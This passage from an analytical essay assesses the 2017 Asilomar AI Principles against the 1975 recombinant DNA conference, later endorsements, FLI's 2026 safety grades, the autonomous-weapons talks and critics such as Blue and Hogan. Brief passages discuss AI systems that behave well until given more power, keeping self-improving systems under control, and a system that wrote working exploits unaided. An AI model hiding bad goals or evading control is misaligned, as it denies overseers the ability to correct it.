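| Longer-term issues | 19. Capability caution | People should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI |
| | 20. Importance | Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and needs matching care and resources |
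| | 21. Risks | Planning and precautions must be in proportion to the expected impact of the risks |
| | 22. Recursive self-improvement | Systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves must be under strict control |
| | 23. Common good | Superintelligence should serve widely shared ideals and all of humanity |

Only four of the original sentences have a subject who could carry them out: "teams" in principle 5, "designers and builders" in 9, "humans" in 16 and "we" in 19. Most of the others describe a desirable state of affairs without saying who should bring it about. The drafters used "must" in only three principles (13, 21 and 22) and preferred "should" elsewhere. Weld also pointed out that many of the principles would still hold if one replaced "artificial intelligence" with biotechnology or pesticides. Shared benefit is an obvious example.

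The longer-term principles are the most distinctive. Eight years after Horvitz and Selman's sceptical panel, attendees voted overwhelmingly for principles that treat superintelligence as something to plan for. Selman was also on the nine-member Asilomar panel that, according to Tegmark, unanimously agreed that superintelligence would probably arrive and that safety research was important. Tegmark doubts that AI researchers would have accepted such principles even in Puerto Rico, where the scariest word in their open letter was "pitfalls".

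### Races between companies and between countries

Principle 5 is more definite than most about who should act and roughly why. "Teams developing AI systems" should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Alexander describes the danger that worried people at the conference: two teams are equally close to building superintelligence, and both are likely to skip safety testing because the first to finish will gain an enormous advantage.

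If proper testing takes six months, a team that tests will finish six months behind a rival that does not, so each team wants to know that the other is testing too. Principle 5 provides no way to find out. It also does not specify what the teams should share or which safety standards they should meet. A company could publish one paper on safety and claim to be cooperating, and outsiders who had not seen its internal testing could not tell whether it had cut corners.

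Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, signed the principles but doubted that the field could behave as they required. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said that AI has no single profession behind it. Architects and doctors need training and licences and have professional codes of ethics, whereas anyone who can write code can work on AI. He thought cooperation would require a shared culture that did not yet exist. In *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Susan Schneider called the similar principle 4 "a nice ideal" that some organisations and governments might not follow.

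Principle 18 is narrower and reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Weld hoped there would be no such race, but complained to the Future of Life Institute that the sentence did not "have any operational form". A race needs at least two participants, and each can blame the other. One government can say that it is only making its weapons more accurate and that the race would end if its rival relaxed. A country that built these weapons while nobody tried to catch up would not be in a race, so it would not break the principle.

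The drafters could have used clearer wording. FLI had published an open letter in 2015 calling for an international ban on autonomous weapons, and one can at least ask whether a government has signed or broken a ban. IIIM, an individual organisation, already had a policy of refusing projects that were paid for by military grants or aimed to create AI-controlled weapons. Anyone with access to its accounts could check whether it had accepted such grants.

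### Whose values, and how anyone would know

Under principle 10, people should design highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". This standard is demanding because "assured" is stronger than "intended", and "throughout" covers situations that the designers did not foresee. The duty presumably falls on whoever designs the system, but the sentence does not specify how autonomous a system must be for the principle to apply. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who signed the principles, wanted to extend the idea to systems that only advise a human decision-maker.

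In 2017 nobody could have given the assurance. Attendees discussed inverse reinforcement learning as one approach. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a system a goal and rewards behaviour that serves it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour, so a system might learn what people value by watching them. As Slate Star Codex explains, people often fail to act on their values, and they may not have the consistent preferences that the method is meant to find. A system could predict human behaviour very well and still form a monstrous view of morality.

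A related proposal was to build systems that treat a reward as evidence about what people want and stay uncertain about the rest. Such a system would have a reason to let a person turn it off, because the person might understand human values better than it did. The technical attendees thought this was possible, but only if researchers rebuilt reinforcement learning from the ground up.

Compliance with principle 10 was also hard to check. Researchers could watch a system do what looked like the right thing, but they could not tell why by looking inside a large neural network. A system with bad goals might behave well until people gave it more power, so testing its behaviour would not be enough to show compliance.

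Even a perfect method of alignment would not settle whose values to use. Lin told Gizmodo that people at Asilomar had talked a lot about value alignment but hardly discussed which values they meant. He thought technologists were uncomfortable with that question, although a system perfectly aligned with the wrong values could be a terrible weapon. Weiner's complaint that the 1975 conference dealt with means and not ends applies here too. In 2017 the subject was at least on the agenda, but participants adopted the principle without settling whose values it meant.

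### Principles for superintelligence

Under Principle 19, which concerns opinions more than conduct, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus. Tegmark uses it to answer the charge that the principles are empty. He admits that some sound as uncontroversial as praising love and motherhood, but argues that many have "real teeth", as one can see by negating them. Declaring superintelligence impossible violates Principle 19, and calling research on AI's existential risks a total waste violates Principle 21.

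His test shows that these two principles exclude views that some people held. It works less well for principle 5, since hardly anyone would openly recommend cutting corners on safety. It also tests only whether someone disagrees with a principle, and an engineer could agree completely with principle 19 without changing anything at work. Principle 19 also covers only assumptions about upper limits on AI, not overconfident predictions that superintelligence is near, and that imbalance was part of what troubled Weld.

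Principle 22 comes closest to a safety rule. It applies to systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity, which "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described would start with such a system.

The word "designed" leaves a large loophole. Suppose a company uses one AI system to write part of the code for the next, while its engineers approve each change. The company could argue that it had designed a programming tool and that humans were doing the improving. Even if it accepted that the principle applied, it would have to decide for itself which measures were strict enough. Attendees also disagreed about how self-improvement would proceed, and a panel at the workshop debated whether it would lead to a "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff".

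Under the last and boldest principle, people should develop superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit everyone, not a single country or organisation. Taken literally, this would rule out building it mainly for profit or national advantage, which is a remarkable thing for a conference with so many people from technology companies to approve. But any company can say that its product will benefit everyone, and most do. A stricter version might have required companies to share control of the system or wait for a public body's approval, and it is hard to imagine 90% of attendees supporting that.

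Lin called this perhaps the most ambitious principle and was glad it was written down. He also saw that if people have no common set of ethical values, someone has to decide whose to follow, and everyone will recommend their own.

### An aim and an instruction

Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" but does not require any particular measure, such as running the system on computers with no internet connection. One of the rules from 1975 was more specific. It required a biologist who wanted to splice random pieces of monkey DNA into bacteria to use a laboratory with low air pressure, so that air flowed in and not out. The biologist knew whether the rule applied and what to do about it, and a visitor with a pressure gauge could check.

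The biologists' statement called for containment that matched the estimated risk, and principle 21 expresses nearly the same aim for AI risks, with precautions "commensurate with their expected impact". But the 1975 organisers also set precautions for each level of risk, which the AI researchers did not do.

Lin's objection to the word "commensurate" shows why the extra steps matter. He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone but had a probability of only 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. If it would kill all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected number of deaths is 75. Three people could respond to this risk differently and all claim that their response was commensurate. Someone who looks only at the probability would ignore it, while someone who looks only at the severity would put it above almost everything else. Someone who uses the expected death toll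 would treat it like a single bad accident, unless they also counted the future generations who would never be born, in which case the number could be enormous.

Detailed instructions for AI would have been much harder to write in 2017 than those for recombinant DNA were in 1975. The biologists knew which experiments they wanted to do next, and laboratories already had equipment for containing dangerous microbes. Nobody had built a superintelligent machine or knew how to contain one, so a detailed rule might have been useless or harmful. This is a good excuse for the lack of detail in principles 10, 22 and 23, but a weaker one for principles 5 and 18, because companies were already competing to develop AI and a ban on autonomous weapons was already under discussion.

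Lin believed that norms could work without legal penalties. His example in Gizmodo was the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had not joined but, he said, obeyed anyway because of the political consequences of defying it. People can usually tell when an army has laid a minefield, but breaches of most of the Asilomar principles are harder to detect. Lin also warned of "a rough ride" if norms were the main protection.

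### Hibbard's refusal to sign

Bill Hibbard, who writes about AI safety and ethics, had been a guest at the Puerto Rico conference, but FLI did not invite him to Asilomar. He refused to sign the principles because they did not require enough transparency. Principles 7 and 8 cover explanations after a system has caused harm or been used in a court case. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) argued that developers should tell everyone what all advanced AI systems are for and how they work.

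Hibbard expected many of the effects of advanced AI to be too subtle for people to notice. For example, a child might learn to talk by talking with a machine, and grow up holding political opinions that the machine's owner had been paid to promote. Principle 12 would give people control over the data they generate, but they could not judge how a company was using that data without knowing the system's purpose. Hibbard also thought the principles left much open to interpretation. "Shared prosperity" could mean subsistence payments for people who had lost their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of AI. Without transparency, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to settle such ambiguities fairly.

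Hibbard answered two objections. The first was that publishing the methods would help criminals and hostile governments build dangerous AI. He replied that data mattered more than algorithms, and that governments could detect secret projects by their heavy use of processors, electricity and network capacity. He added that respectable companies hide things too, as Volkswagen had done with the software that cheated emissions tests. The second objection was that openness would make companies and countries lose their competitive advantage. He accepted that it would, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify the loss.

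Hibbard's reply about algorithms is the weaker part of his case, because a group that could not invent a method might still be able to copy it. His point about ambiguity is much stronger. If a principle has several possible meanings, outsiders need to see what a company is doing before they can argue about whether it has complied. His own proposal needed more detail, since he did not define an "advanced" system or name anyone to enforce disclosure, and a company could describe its purposes vaguely. But people could at least check whether the company had published a description, whereas they could not check even that much for most of the 23 principles.

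## 2017 to 2026: what followed from the principles, and the case against them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the principles as an open letter, and thousands of people who had not been at Asilomar signed it. FLI gives the total as 5,720. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, a Wikipedia article, lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, a little under a third of the total, and 3,923 others. Most of the researchers seem to have signed early. An older copy of the letter, FLI's *AI Principles*, already listed 1,200 of them, and a California resolution gives nearly the same figure for March 2018.

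The signatories include Hassabis, Bengio, Russell, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Signing committed nobody to anything that an outsider could easily check, so the number of signatures is hard to interpret. FLI's earlier letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons has 34,378 signatures, about six times as many as the principles. The two texts were publicized differently, but the comparison suggests that a text doesn't have to be vague to attract many signatures.

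### Official endorsements

In 2018, California's legislature endorsed the principles in a concurrent resolution, which expresses the legislature's opinion and is not a law. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) nevertheless announced that the state had "unanimously adopted legislation" in support. Plural Policy's *ACR 215*, a record of the resolution's progress, lists 73 sponsors and shows that the Assembly passed it on 25 June 2018 and the Senate on 30 August.

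The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reprints all the principles and supports them as "guiding values" for AI and for public policy on it. It requires nothing of any company or state agency, and its only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send out copies. FLI acknowledged in its announcement that the principles set no enforceable rules, though it called the vote historic.

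Assembly members tried to renew the endorsement in 2023. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the new resolution "virtually identical" to the old one. It said that six years was "several lifetimes" in technology, but that the principles were as relevant as ever. The Assembly passed the resolution by 74 votes to none that August. The Senate then referred it to its judiciary committee, which is the last step listed in Plural Policy's *ACR 96*. The analysis was probably right that the principles were still relevant, but they had aged so well partly because they were so general.

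FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre also submitted the principles to a Vermont House committee on 28 April 2021, when he testified on two AI bills, according to the Vermont General Assembly's list of documents. The committee later combined the bills, and the House passed the result unanimously. *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*, a statement by the Vermont advocacy group VPIRG, quotes the lead sponsor as saying that the bill addressed recommendations from the state's own AI task force. The sponsor did not mention Asilomar. FLI's testimony may have helped the bill, but there is no sign that the principles shaped it.

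Their influence on later lists of AI principles is more plausible. The Future of Life Institute calls them "formative" for many later efforts in AI ethics and governance. Even the critics Blue and Hogan accept that they were among the first such principles addressed to the public and that they helped set the agenda for others, citing a 2020 survey of AI principles by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues. But influence is hard to distinguish from shared sources. The institute compiled its first draft from existing reports that later authors could also have read, so a principle such as transparency could appear in a later list without having come from Asilomar.

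The Asilomar name is also still in use. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at the same conference centre to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out new principles from that meeting. The five organisers adopted them "on the basis of deliberations" there, whereas in 2017 FLI had surveyed every participant on each principle.

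### Why no agency did what NIH had done

In 1976, sixteen months after the biologists met at Asilomar, NIH made their recommendations a condition of its grants. Unsurprisingly, no agency did anything similar with the Asilomar AI Principles.

The biologists had asked NIH for a rule-making committee before they met, so one was ready to adopt their statement as soon as the conference ended. FLI's principles contain no comparably specific request to any public body. Principle 3 recommends only a healthy exchange between researchers and policy-makers.

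NIH could also enforce its rules easily because it paid for most of the research. Companies such as Google and Facebook paid for their own AI research, so no public funder could threaten to withdraw grants. The 1976 rules did not cover private laboratories, which now do much of the most advanced AI work. A government would have needed legislation from the start to regulate them.

Even a willing legislature would have found little in the principles to enact. To make principle 5 compulsory, California, for example, would have had to decide which companies counted as "teams developing AI systems", which safety standards they must meet, what information they must share with competitors and who would inspect them. The principle would have supplied only the law's aim. NIH's officials, by contrast, had a detailed list of precautions to start from.

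Legislators eventually made binding rules for AI, including the European Union's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that five leading companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. These frameworks explain how a company will identify and control serious risks, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. The timing suggests that legal deadlines led companies to write more detailed commitments than the principles had asked for.

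### Principle 5 and the race between companies

Under Principle 5, developers should cooperate instead of cutting corners on safety. FLI's index describes in fair detail how the leading companies were behaving by June 2026. FLI collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and a panel of seven experts graded each company from A to F. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire.

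| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The industry was weakest in "existential safety," which covers a company's plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, its safety research, and its internal monitoring.

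The finding most relevant to principle 5 is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop work on their own initiative if their systems approached certain danger levels. Some now made stopping depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had anything durable to replace it.

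A conditional pledge is easy to defend, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But such pledges can fail to stop anyone. Two companies might each promise to stop at a certain level of danger unless a competitor is about to reach it too. If they are equally close to that level, each can cite the other as a reason to continue, and both can reach it without breaking their promises. Principle 5 was supposed to prevent this situation, but it doesn't settle which company should stop first.

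AI companies have cooperated to some extent. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on AI safety. FLI's panel also credited OpenAI with letting outsiders test its systems and Anthropic with promising outside audits. These steps are in line with principle 5, although the panel did not say the principles caused them. But the panel also wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the company's safety advisory group, and it could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement. In both companies, the people under most pressure to keep up with rivals might therefore also be able to decide to cut corners on safety.

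Signing the principles did not guarantee a good grade. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed them. So did Musk, who had also helped pay for the conference. His company xAI got an F, and the panel found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

The index is not a neutral source, because FLI campaigns for tighter control of AI. Russell, one of the seven graders, signed the principles and has advised FLI. On the index's web page, FLI quotes him as saying that "the capabilities race has become more extreme" and that companies now plan to release systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. The claim about unsafe releases goes further than the evidence about weakened pledges, since a company can drop a promise to stop without intending to release something dangerous. Other graders might also have given different marks. But anyone can verify a change to a published pledge, so the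 main finding does not depend on the panel's opinions.

On that evidence, competition was loosening companies' safety commitments, so they had not followed principle 5 where it mattered most. They might have behaved even worse without the principle, but this cannot be tested, and nobody has produced an example of a company that slowed down because of it.

### Principle 18 and the Geneva talks

Principle 18 says countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. The best recent evidence on whether they are doing so comes from Geneva, where members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met for a week in November 2026. Any of the treaty's 128 member states can block a decision.

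Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on killer robots quickly, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russian objections to the procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words. After four in the morning on 21 November, they agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be binding.

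The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Max Tegmark of FLI complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, that governments had settled for more talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities".

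Tegmark's count also shows that the talks began before the principles were written, so the Geneva agreement is poor evidence that principle 18 had any effect. The agreement also doesn't prevent an arms race in the meantime. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States both want fewer restrictions on developing these weapons. Activists say that drones able to choose their own targets have already been used in some conflicts, though armies have not yet adopted them widely. Governments seem to be competing to develop autonomous weapons, but they could still agree on limits before the weapons become common.

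The consensus rule gives each government far more power to block agreement than FLI's 90% threshold gave anyone at Asilomar. The proposal for binding rules would still have failed under FLI's threshold, because its roughly 100 supporters would make up only about 78% of the convention even if all of them were members. A text that the major military powers could accept in 2026 had to be nearly as loose as principle 18. Some observers and former military officials now suggest that states consider a process outside the convention. That might produce a stronger treaty, but Russia and the United States could decline to join it.

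According to FLI's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their systems, but between 2024 and 2026 they also reversed course and began to seek defence work. Anthropic kept some limits, and gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Principle 18 does not cover most military uses of AI. The index also reports that journalists asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible part in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. Principle 18 has the same limit. Even if a machine picks out targets faster than anyone can properly check them, a government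 can argue that the weapon is not autonomous as long as a person gives the final approval.

### Three charges from Blue and Hogan

The criticism that two principles failed is partly a complaint that they were weak, and a defender can answer that nobody else had done better by 2017. Blue and Hogan, of the University of Calgary and Queen's University in Ontario, make the more serious accusation that the principles did harm. They charge FLI with using the Asilomar model to promote longtermism, restrict public participation and strengthen industry's control over the rules for AI.

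They define longtermism as a belief system, social movement and policy narrative that aims to protect people in the distant future by preventing technological catastrophes now. William MacAskill, the philosopher they credit with the term, uses it more narrowly, for the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Because their definition includes the movement's members and money as well as its ideas, the presence of a longtermist speaker counts as evidence about the principles, which makes the first charge easier to support.

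As evidence for this charge, they name Nick Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and Elon Musk as longtermists who spoke at the conference. They also point to the principles' opening reference to helping people "in the decades and centuries ahead" and to the assumption that superintelligence will arrive. In their view, talk of future catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI systems were already doing through surveillance, racial and sexual discrimination, poor working conditions and damage to the environment.

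The text gives the critics some support, since none of the 23 principles mentions discrimination or the environment. The critics also point out that principle 12 gives people rights over the data they generate but not over data that others collect about them. A person might be able to delete their own posts, for example, but not a file that a company had compiled by watching them.

Even so, only five of the principles are about longer-term issues. Others cover privacy, explanations for harm and AI in the courts, which were all practical matters in 2017. People who expect superintelligence within their lifetime can also worry about it without caring about the distant future. Kurzweil, for example, is best known for predicting it within decades. Some dangers have already appeared. FLI's index describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software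 and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, for as little as $50 a run.

The paper is weakest on the origins of longtermism. Blue and Hogan attribute effective altruism to Bostrom and describe it as a belief in creating wealth for the public good. It is actually a movement, which MacAskill helped found, for working out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They also write that longtermists perpetuate racist and sexist attitudes with roots in eugenics. They cite other critics for this but quote nothing from the principles, and in a footnote they call the details beyond the scope of their paper. Scientists did discuss eugenics in the debates before 1975, so the question is fair, but an accusation this serious needed evidence about the principles themselves.

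Their second charge is much stronger. FLI chose the guests, and the public could watch most of the talks afterwards but could not shape the agenda or the text. The paper lists six leading critics of the AI industry who did not take part, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini. It weakens its own case by putting attendance at 1,000, because the actual meeting of about 150 people was more exclusive.

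Not all of the absences show exclusion. The paper criticizes the absence of the Distributed AI Research Institute, but Gebru did not found it until 2021. It also counts it against FLI that such critics did not sign its 2023 letter calling for a pause. Gebru and Bender had publicly denounced that letter, so their missing signatures do not show that FLI excluded them. The American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch were at the 2017 conference, so some participants did have the job of defending the public against powerful institutions. But inviting a few campaigners is no substitute for letting the public take part. The board of Cambridge residents had shown in 1976 that ordinary people could do this competently.

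On industry control, the authors describe the organisers as wealthy people and technology institutions, "all with vested financial interests in AI development". This is true of Musk and the companies, but it is a careless description of a group that included university physicists. They also write that much of the conference dealt with ways to get round regulation. But one of the session descriptions they quote is about how to update legal systems and treaties to be fairer and "keep pace with AI", which sounds more like a request for new law.

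A better example would have been Google's dismissal of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who both worked on AI ethics there. The paper does mention it, as proof that good principles do not change how companies behave. That conclusion is reasonable, but it shows that the principles were weak, not that they made industry stronger, as the paper charges. Proving that charge would require a case where legislators held back because companies had endorsed the principles. California's resolution comes closest. Kevin Kiley, who led the effort, praised it for reinforcing the state's "competitive edge", and it required nothing of the companies. But there is no evidence that legislators passed it in place of a binding law.

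Blue and Hogan warn that public engagement can become a ritual that changes nothing, so they want more than a wider range of participants. They want people to debate what AI research is for, its profits to be shared more widely, and the public to have the power to stop harmful uses. Their argument covers who owns the technology as well as Hurlbut's question of who gets to define the problem.

### FLI's defence

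The Future of Life Institute (FLI) openly supports expert meetings. It describes its conferences as "invite-only" and argues that bringing together people from industry and academia, and from across the world, improves everyone's understanding. After the California vote, its policy lead, Jessica Cussins, hoped that the principles would give policymakers, researchers "and other stakeholders" a framework of shared values. In 2017 it was useful to have rival companies, economists, philosophers and campaigners in one place, and a much more open meeting might not have attracted the heads of the laboratories.

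This defence is only partly convincing. FLI may have wanted a wide range of people to share the values, but it settled the wording with its own guests. Legislators and members of the public could endorse the list afterwards but not amend it.

FLI's later conduct is a better answer, at least to the claim that it serves industry. FLI has moved a long way from voluntary principles. In October 2025 it published findings that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI, with oversight more like that for medicines than industry "self-regulation". In February 2026 Tegmark argued that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and called on lawmakers to put limits into law. The following month Florida's governor told state agencies to work with FLI on a form for reporting harm from AI and on training for crisis counsellors. The index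 also now grades every company on current harms.

FLI publicly gives a failing grade to its co-founder's old benefactor and asks governments to regulate the whole industry, so it is not a very convincing front for that industry. Blue and Hogan could fairly reply that their paper is about how the principles were created, which later campaigns can't change, and that FLI still writes the questions in an opinion survey. But FLI itself seems to have concluded that voluntary agreement is not enough, which is strong evidence against relying on the 2017 approach.

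### Companies, products and an unmeasured risk

Berg praised the 1975 conference in his 2008 essay, but he also warned that it might not be repeatable. Blue and Hogan quote his advice that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible. He wrote that "it will simply be too late" once corporate scientists dominate a field.

A university biologist who gave up an experiment in 1974 risked losing time, reputation or a prize. A company scientist usually can't make that decision alone, and a company that stops may lose customers and investors as well. It also has reasons to keep its methods secret from anyone who might check them. Despite Stanford's patent application, few people at the 1975 conference worked under those pressures.

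The 2017 conference came too late by Berg's standard, because companies were already leading the field. If AI ever had a moment like the one he described, it was probably around the 2009 panel, before the surge of commercial investment that Selman later mentioned.

AI was also already in use. The biologists of 1975 had no recombinant products on the market, so they could agree on precautions before anyone depended on the results. California's resolution lists image recognition, translation, automated trading and several other abilities AI systems had by 2018. Precautions for AI have to cover products that millions of people use, and may require a company to withdraw something its customers rely on. But people could study harm that had already happened, which the biologists couldn't do. Blue and Hogan are right that this made it odd for a 2017 conference to give so much attention to future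 systems, even if those systems were also worth discussing.

The field of AI is also much larger. The 1975 conference brought together a good part of a small research community. The AI and robotics researchers who signed the principles outnumber everyone at that conference by more than ten to one, and they are only a fraction of the people working on AI. Far fewer organisations build the most powerful systems, and FLI needed only nine to cover the leading companies in the United States, China and Europe. An agreement among nine companies would be easier to negotiate than one among thousands of researchers, but the companies are direct competitors in rival countries.

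Finally, researchers have no agreed way to measure the most serious risks. The biologists' first estimates were largely intuitive too, but they soon had a survival limit to test their weakened bacteria against. AI researchers can measure some dangerous abilities, for instance by asking a system to find security flaws, but they have no comparable number for the chance that people will lose control of AI. In its index, FLI's panel was still asking Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to replace vague thresholds with measurable ones, nine years after attendees at Asilomar agreed that precautions should be "commensurate" with the risk.

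### What carries over from genetics

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concludes that none is a perfect match, and that the best model for governing AI depends on what AI turns out to be like.

| If AI is... | Closest model | What governments might do |
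|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment they can monitor | Nuclear technology | Set up an international agency that inspects and shares benefits |
| Not very dangerous | The internet | Fund research and leave most standards to private bodies |
| Very dangerous but cheap to build | Genetic engineering | Work with trusted scientific bodies to agree on norms |

Vermeer thinks the 1975 precedent succeeded because a fairly small community agreed that the risks were real and kept to technical questions. He contrasts it with human embryo editing, where ethics mattered more and agreement was harder to reach. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, despite official rules and warnings from other scientists. Some researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. A Chinese court later sent the scientist to prison.

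He finds the role of trusted organisations the most transferable part of the Asilomar model. Scientists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, but they relied on bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences to bring people together and turn their views into guidelines. He suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards for the US government, could do this for AI, along with the National Science Foundation and the academies. An international body might follow the model of the World Health Organization.

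This is sensible, but it leaves out much of what made the 1976 rules work. Vermeer describes these bodies as clarifying researchers' views "rather than acting as independent authorities who dictated results". But NIH could also tighten the scientists' rules and withhold grants. A trusted body without those powers might produce another list that companies are free to ignore.

Some of the similarities he draws are also doubtful. He writes that private companies lead development in both AI and genetic engineering, which may be true of genetics today but was not in 1975. He also says that genetic engineering has no dual use, meaning no military as well as peaceful application, although he cautions that this describes policy at the time of the conference. He quotes the Soviet delegates at Asilomar, who joined the consensus and said that "a world partitioned politically could nevertheless hold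 an undivided scientific community". Given the secret weapons programme that Cobb describes, this was less reassuring than it sounded, and countries competing over AI have the same reason to doubt one another's assurances.

He sees a clearer difference in what there is to control. Genetic engineers work with cell cultures and patients, which inspectors can find. AI research mostly produces software, which people can copy and send abroad in moments. Controls on software can go badly, as they did with encryption. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption for two decades, but determined users obtained it anyway and American companies lost sales. The weakened versions made for export also left security flaws that lasted long after the government lifted most of the restrictions.

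Vermeer thinks the most advanced AI may resemble nuclear technology more closely, provided that it stays expensive and governments can monitor the chips and data centres that developers use to build it. He applies the genetics model only to dangerous systems that are cheap to build. If he is right, the 1975 conference is a better guide to governing small developers than to governing the large companies whose leaders came to Asilomar in 2017.

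## February 2025: the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar

From 23 to 26 February 2025, about 300 people met at the same conference centre for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", a summit marking fifty years since the recombinant DNA conference. Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute in Philadelphia organised it, according to the institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice, led the planning. Drew Endy of Stanford, another organiser, is a pioneer of synthetic biology, in which researchers design organisms or parts of them using DNA made to order.

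The 1975 conference had one subject. The summit had five themes:

- research on disease-causing organisms, and biological weapons
- AI and biotechnology
- synthetic cells, which researchers assemble from simpler parts, and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones
- engineered organisms for use outside the laboratory
- the future of biotechnology, including who should control it and who should benefit

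The AI theme covered AI tools for biologists, such as models that predict or generate genetic sequences, and the danger that someone might misuse them. The summit did not deal with AI in general, and its themes did not include autonomous weapons or superintelligence, both subjects of the 2017 principles.

### A wider guest list and agenda

In his welcome address, Campos set out three competing memories of the 1975 conference and described the summit as an attempt to grapple with "some of the challenges and criticisms" of the original. Many of the organisers' choices fit that description.

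The most obvious difference from 1975 was the guest list. The guests came from 25 countries, according to Making Science Public, and Cernea Clark reports that they ranged from undergraduates to Nobel Prize winners and included regulators, social scientists, entrepreneurs and artists. Cobb writes that nobody from China or the Global South attended the 1975 conference, but both had participants this time. African and South American campaigners for genetically modified crops attended, as did critics of biotechnology from Europe and the United States and Indigenous people who wanted control over the genetic resources of their regions.

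The organisers also recruited a group of early-career researchers, whom they called "next generation leaders". Cernea Clark puts their number at 60, about a fifth of everyone there. Endy told the American broadcaster NPR that bringing in younger people was a deliberate change. The group had its own chairs and opened with a statement that biologists should put as much effort into fair and democratic institutions as into the technology. Cobb found that its members started some of the most combative discussions, usually about equity and access rather than technical details.

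The agenda was also wider and included biological weapons, which the organisers had left out in 1975. Yousif Shamoo, a biologist at Rice, argued that later revelations that governments and others had defied the Biological Weapons Convention made a new condemnation necessary. Under the theme on biotechnology's future, participants could discuss the goals of biotechnology as well as its methods. *The Future of Biotech Governance*, from the international biotechnology research centre ICGEB, lists access, education and Indigenous biotechnology among its topics.

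The theme on life outside the laboratory covered engineered organisms that are meant to be released, so containment measures such as airlocks are no help. American farmers already spread engineered nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres, and John Marken of Caltech, who co-chaired the theme, described bacteria that could live in concrete and repair its cracks. Participants spent several hours discussing how to measure the risks, which James Watson, heckling in 1975, had said nobody could do. Someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for this, but it did not.

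The organisers played tapes of the 1975 debates in the chapel where they had been held. Stanley Cohen, a named inventor on the disputed patent, and Janet Mertz, the student who had given up her experiment, were at a roundtable called "Voices from 1975".

The organisers changed less on other points, and they still decided who could come. Stevens and Newman, writing just before the summit, reported that the organisers had invited some critics from civil society but had turned away at least one critic who was a practising scientist. Members of the public could visit the historical displays, and small groups could stand outside the workshop rooms while the early-career researchers explained the issues to them. Journalists had to register, and participants could declare any working discussion off the record. The organisers also encouraged journalists to publish nothing until the meeting ended,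 and the reporters of 1975 had accepted a similar embargo.

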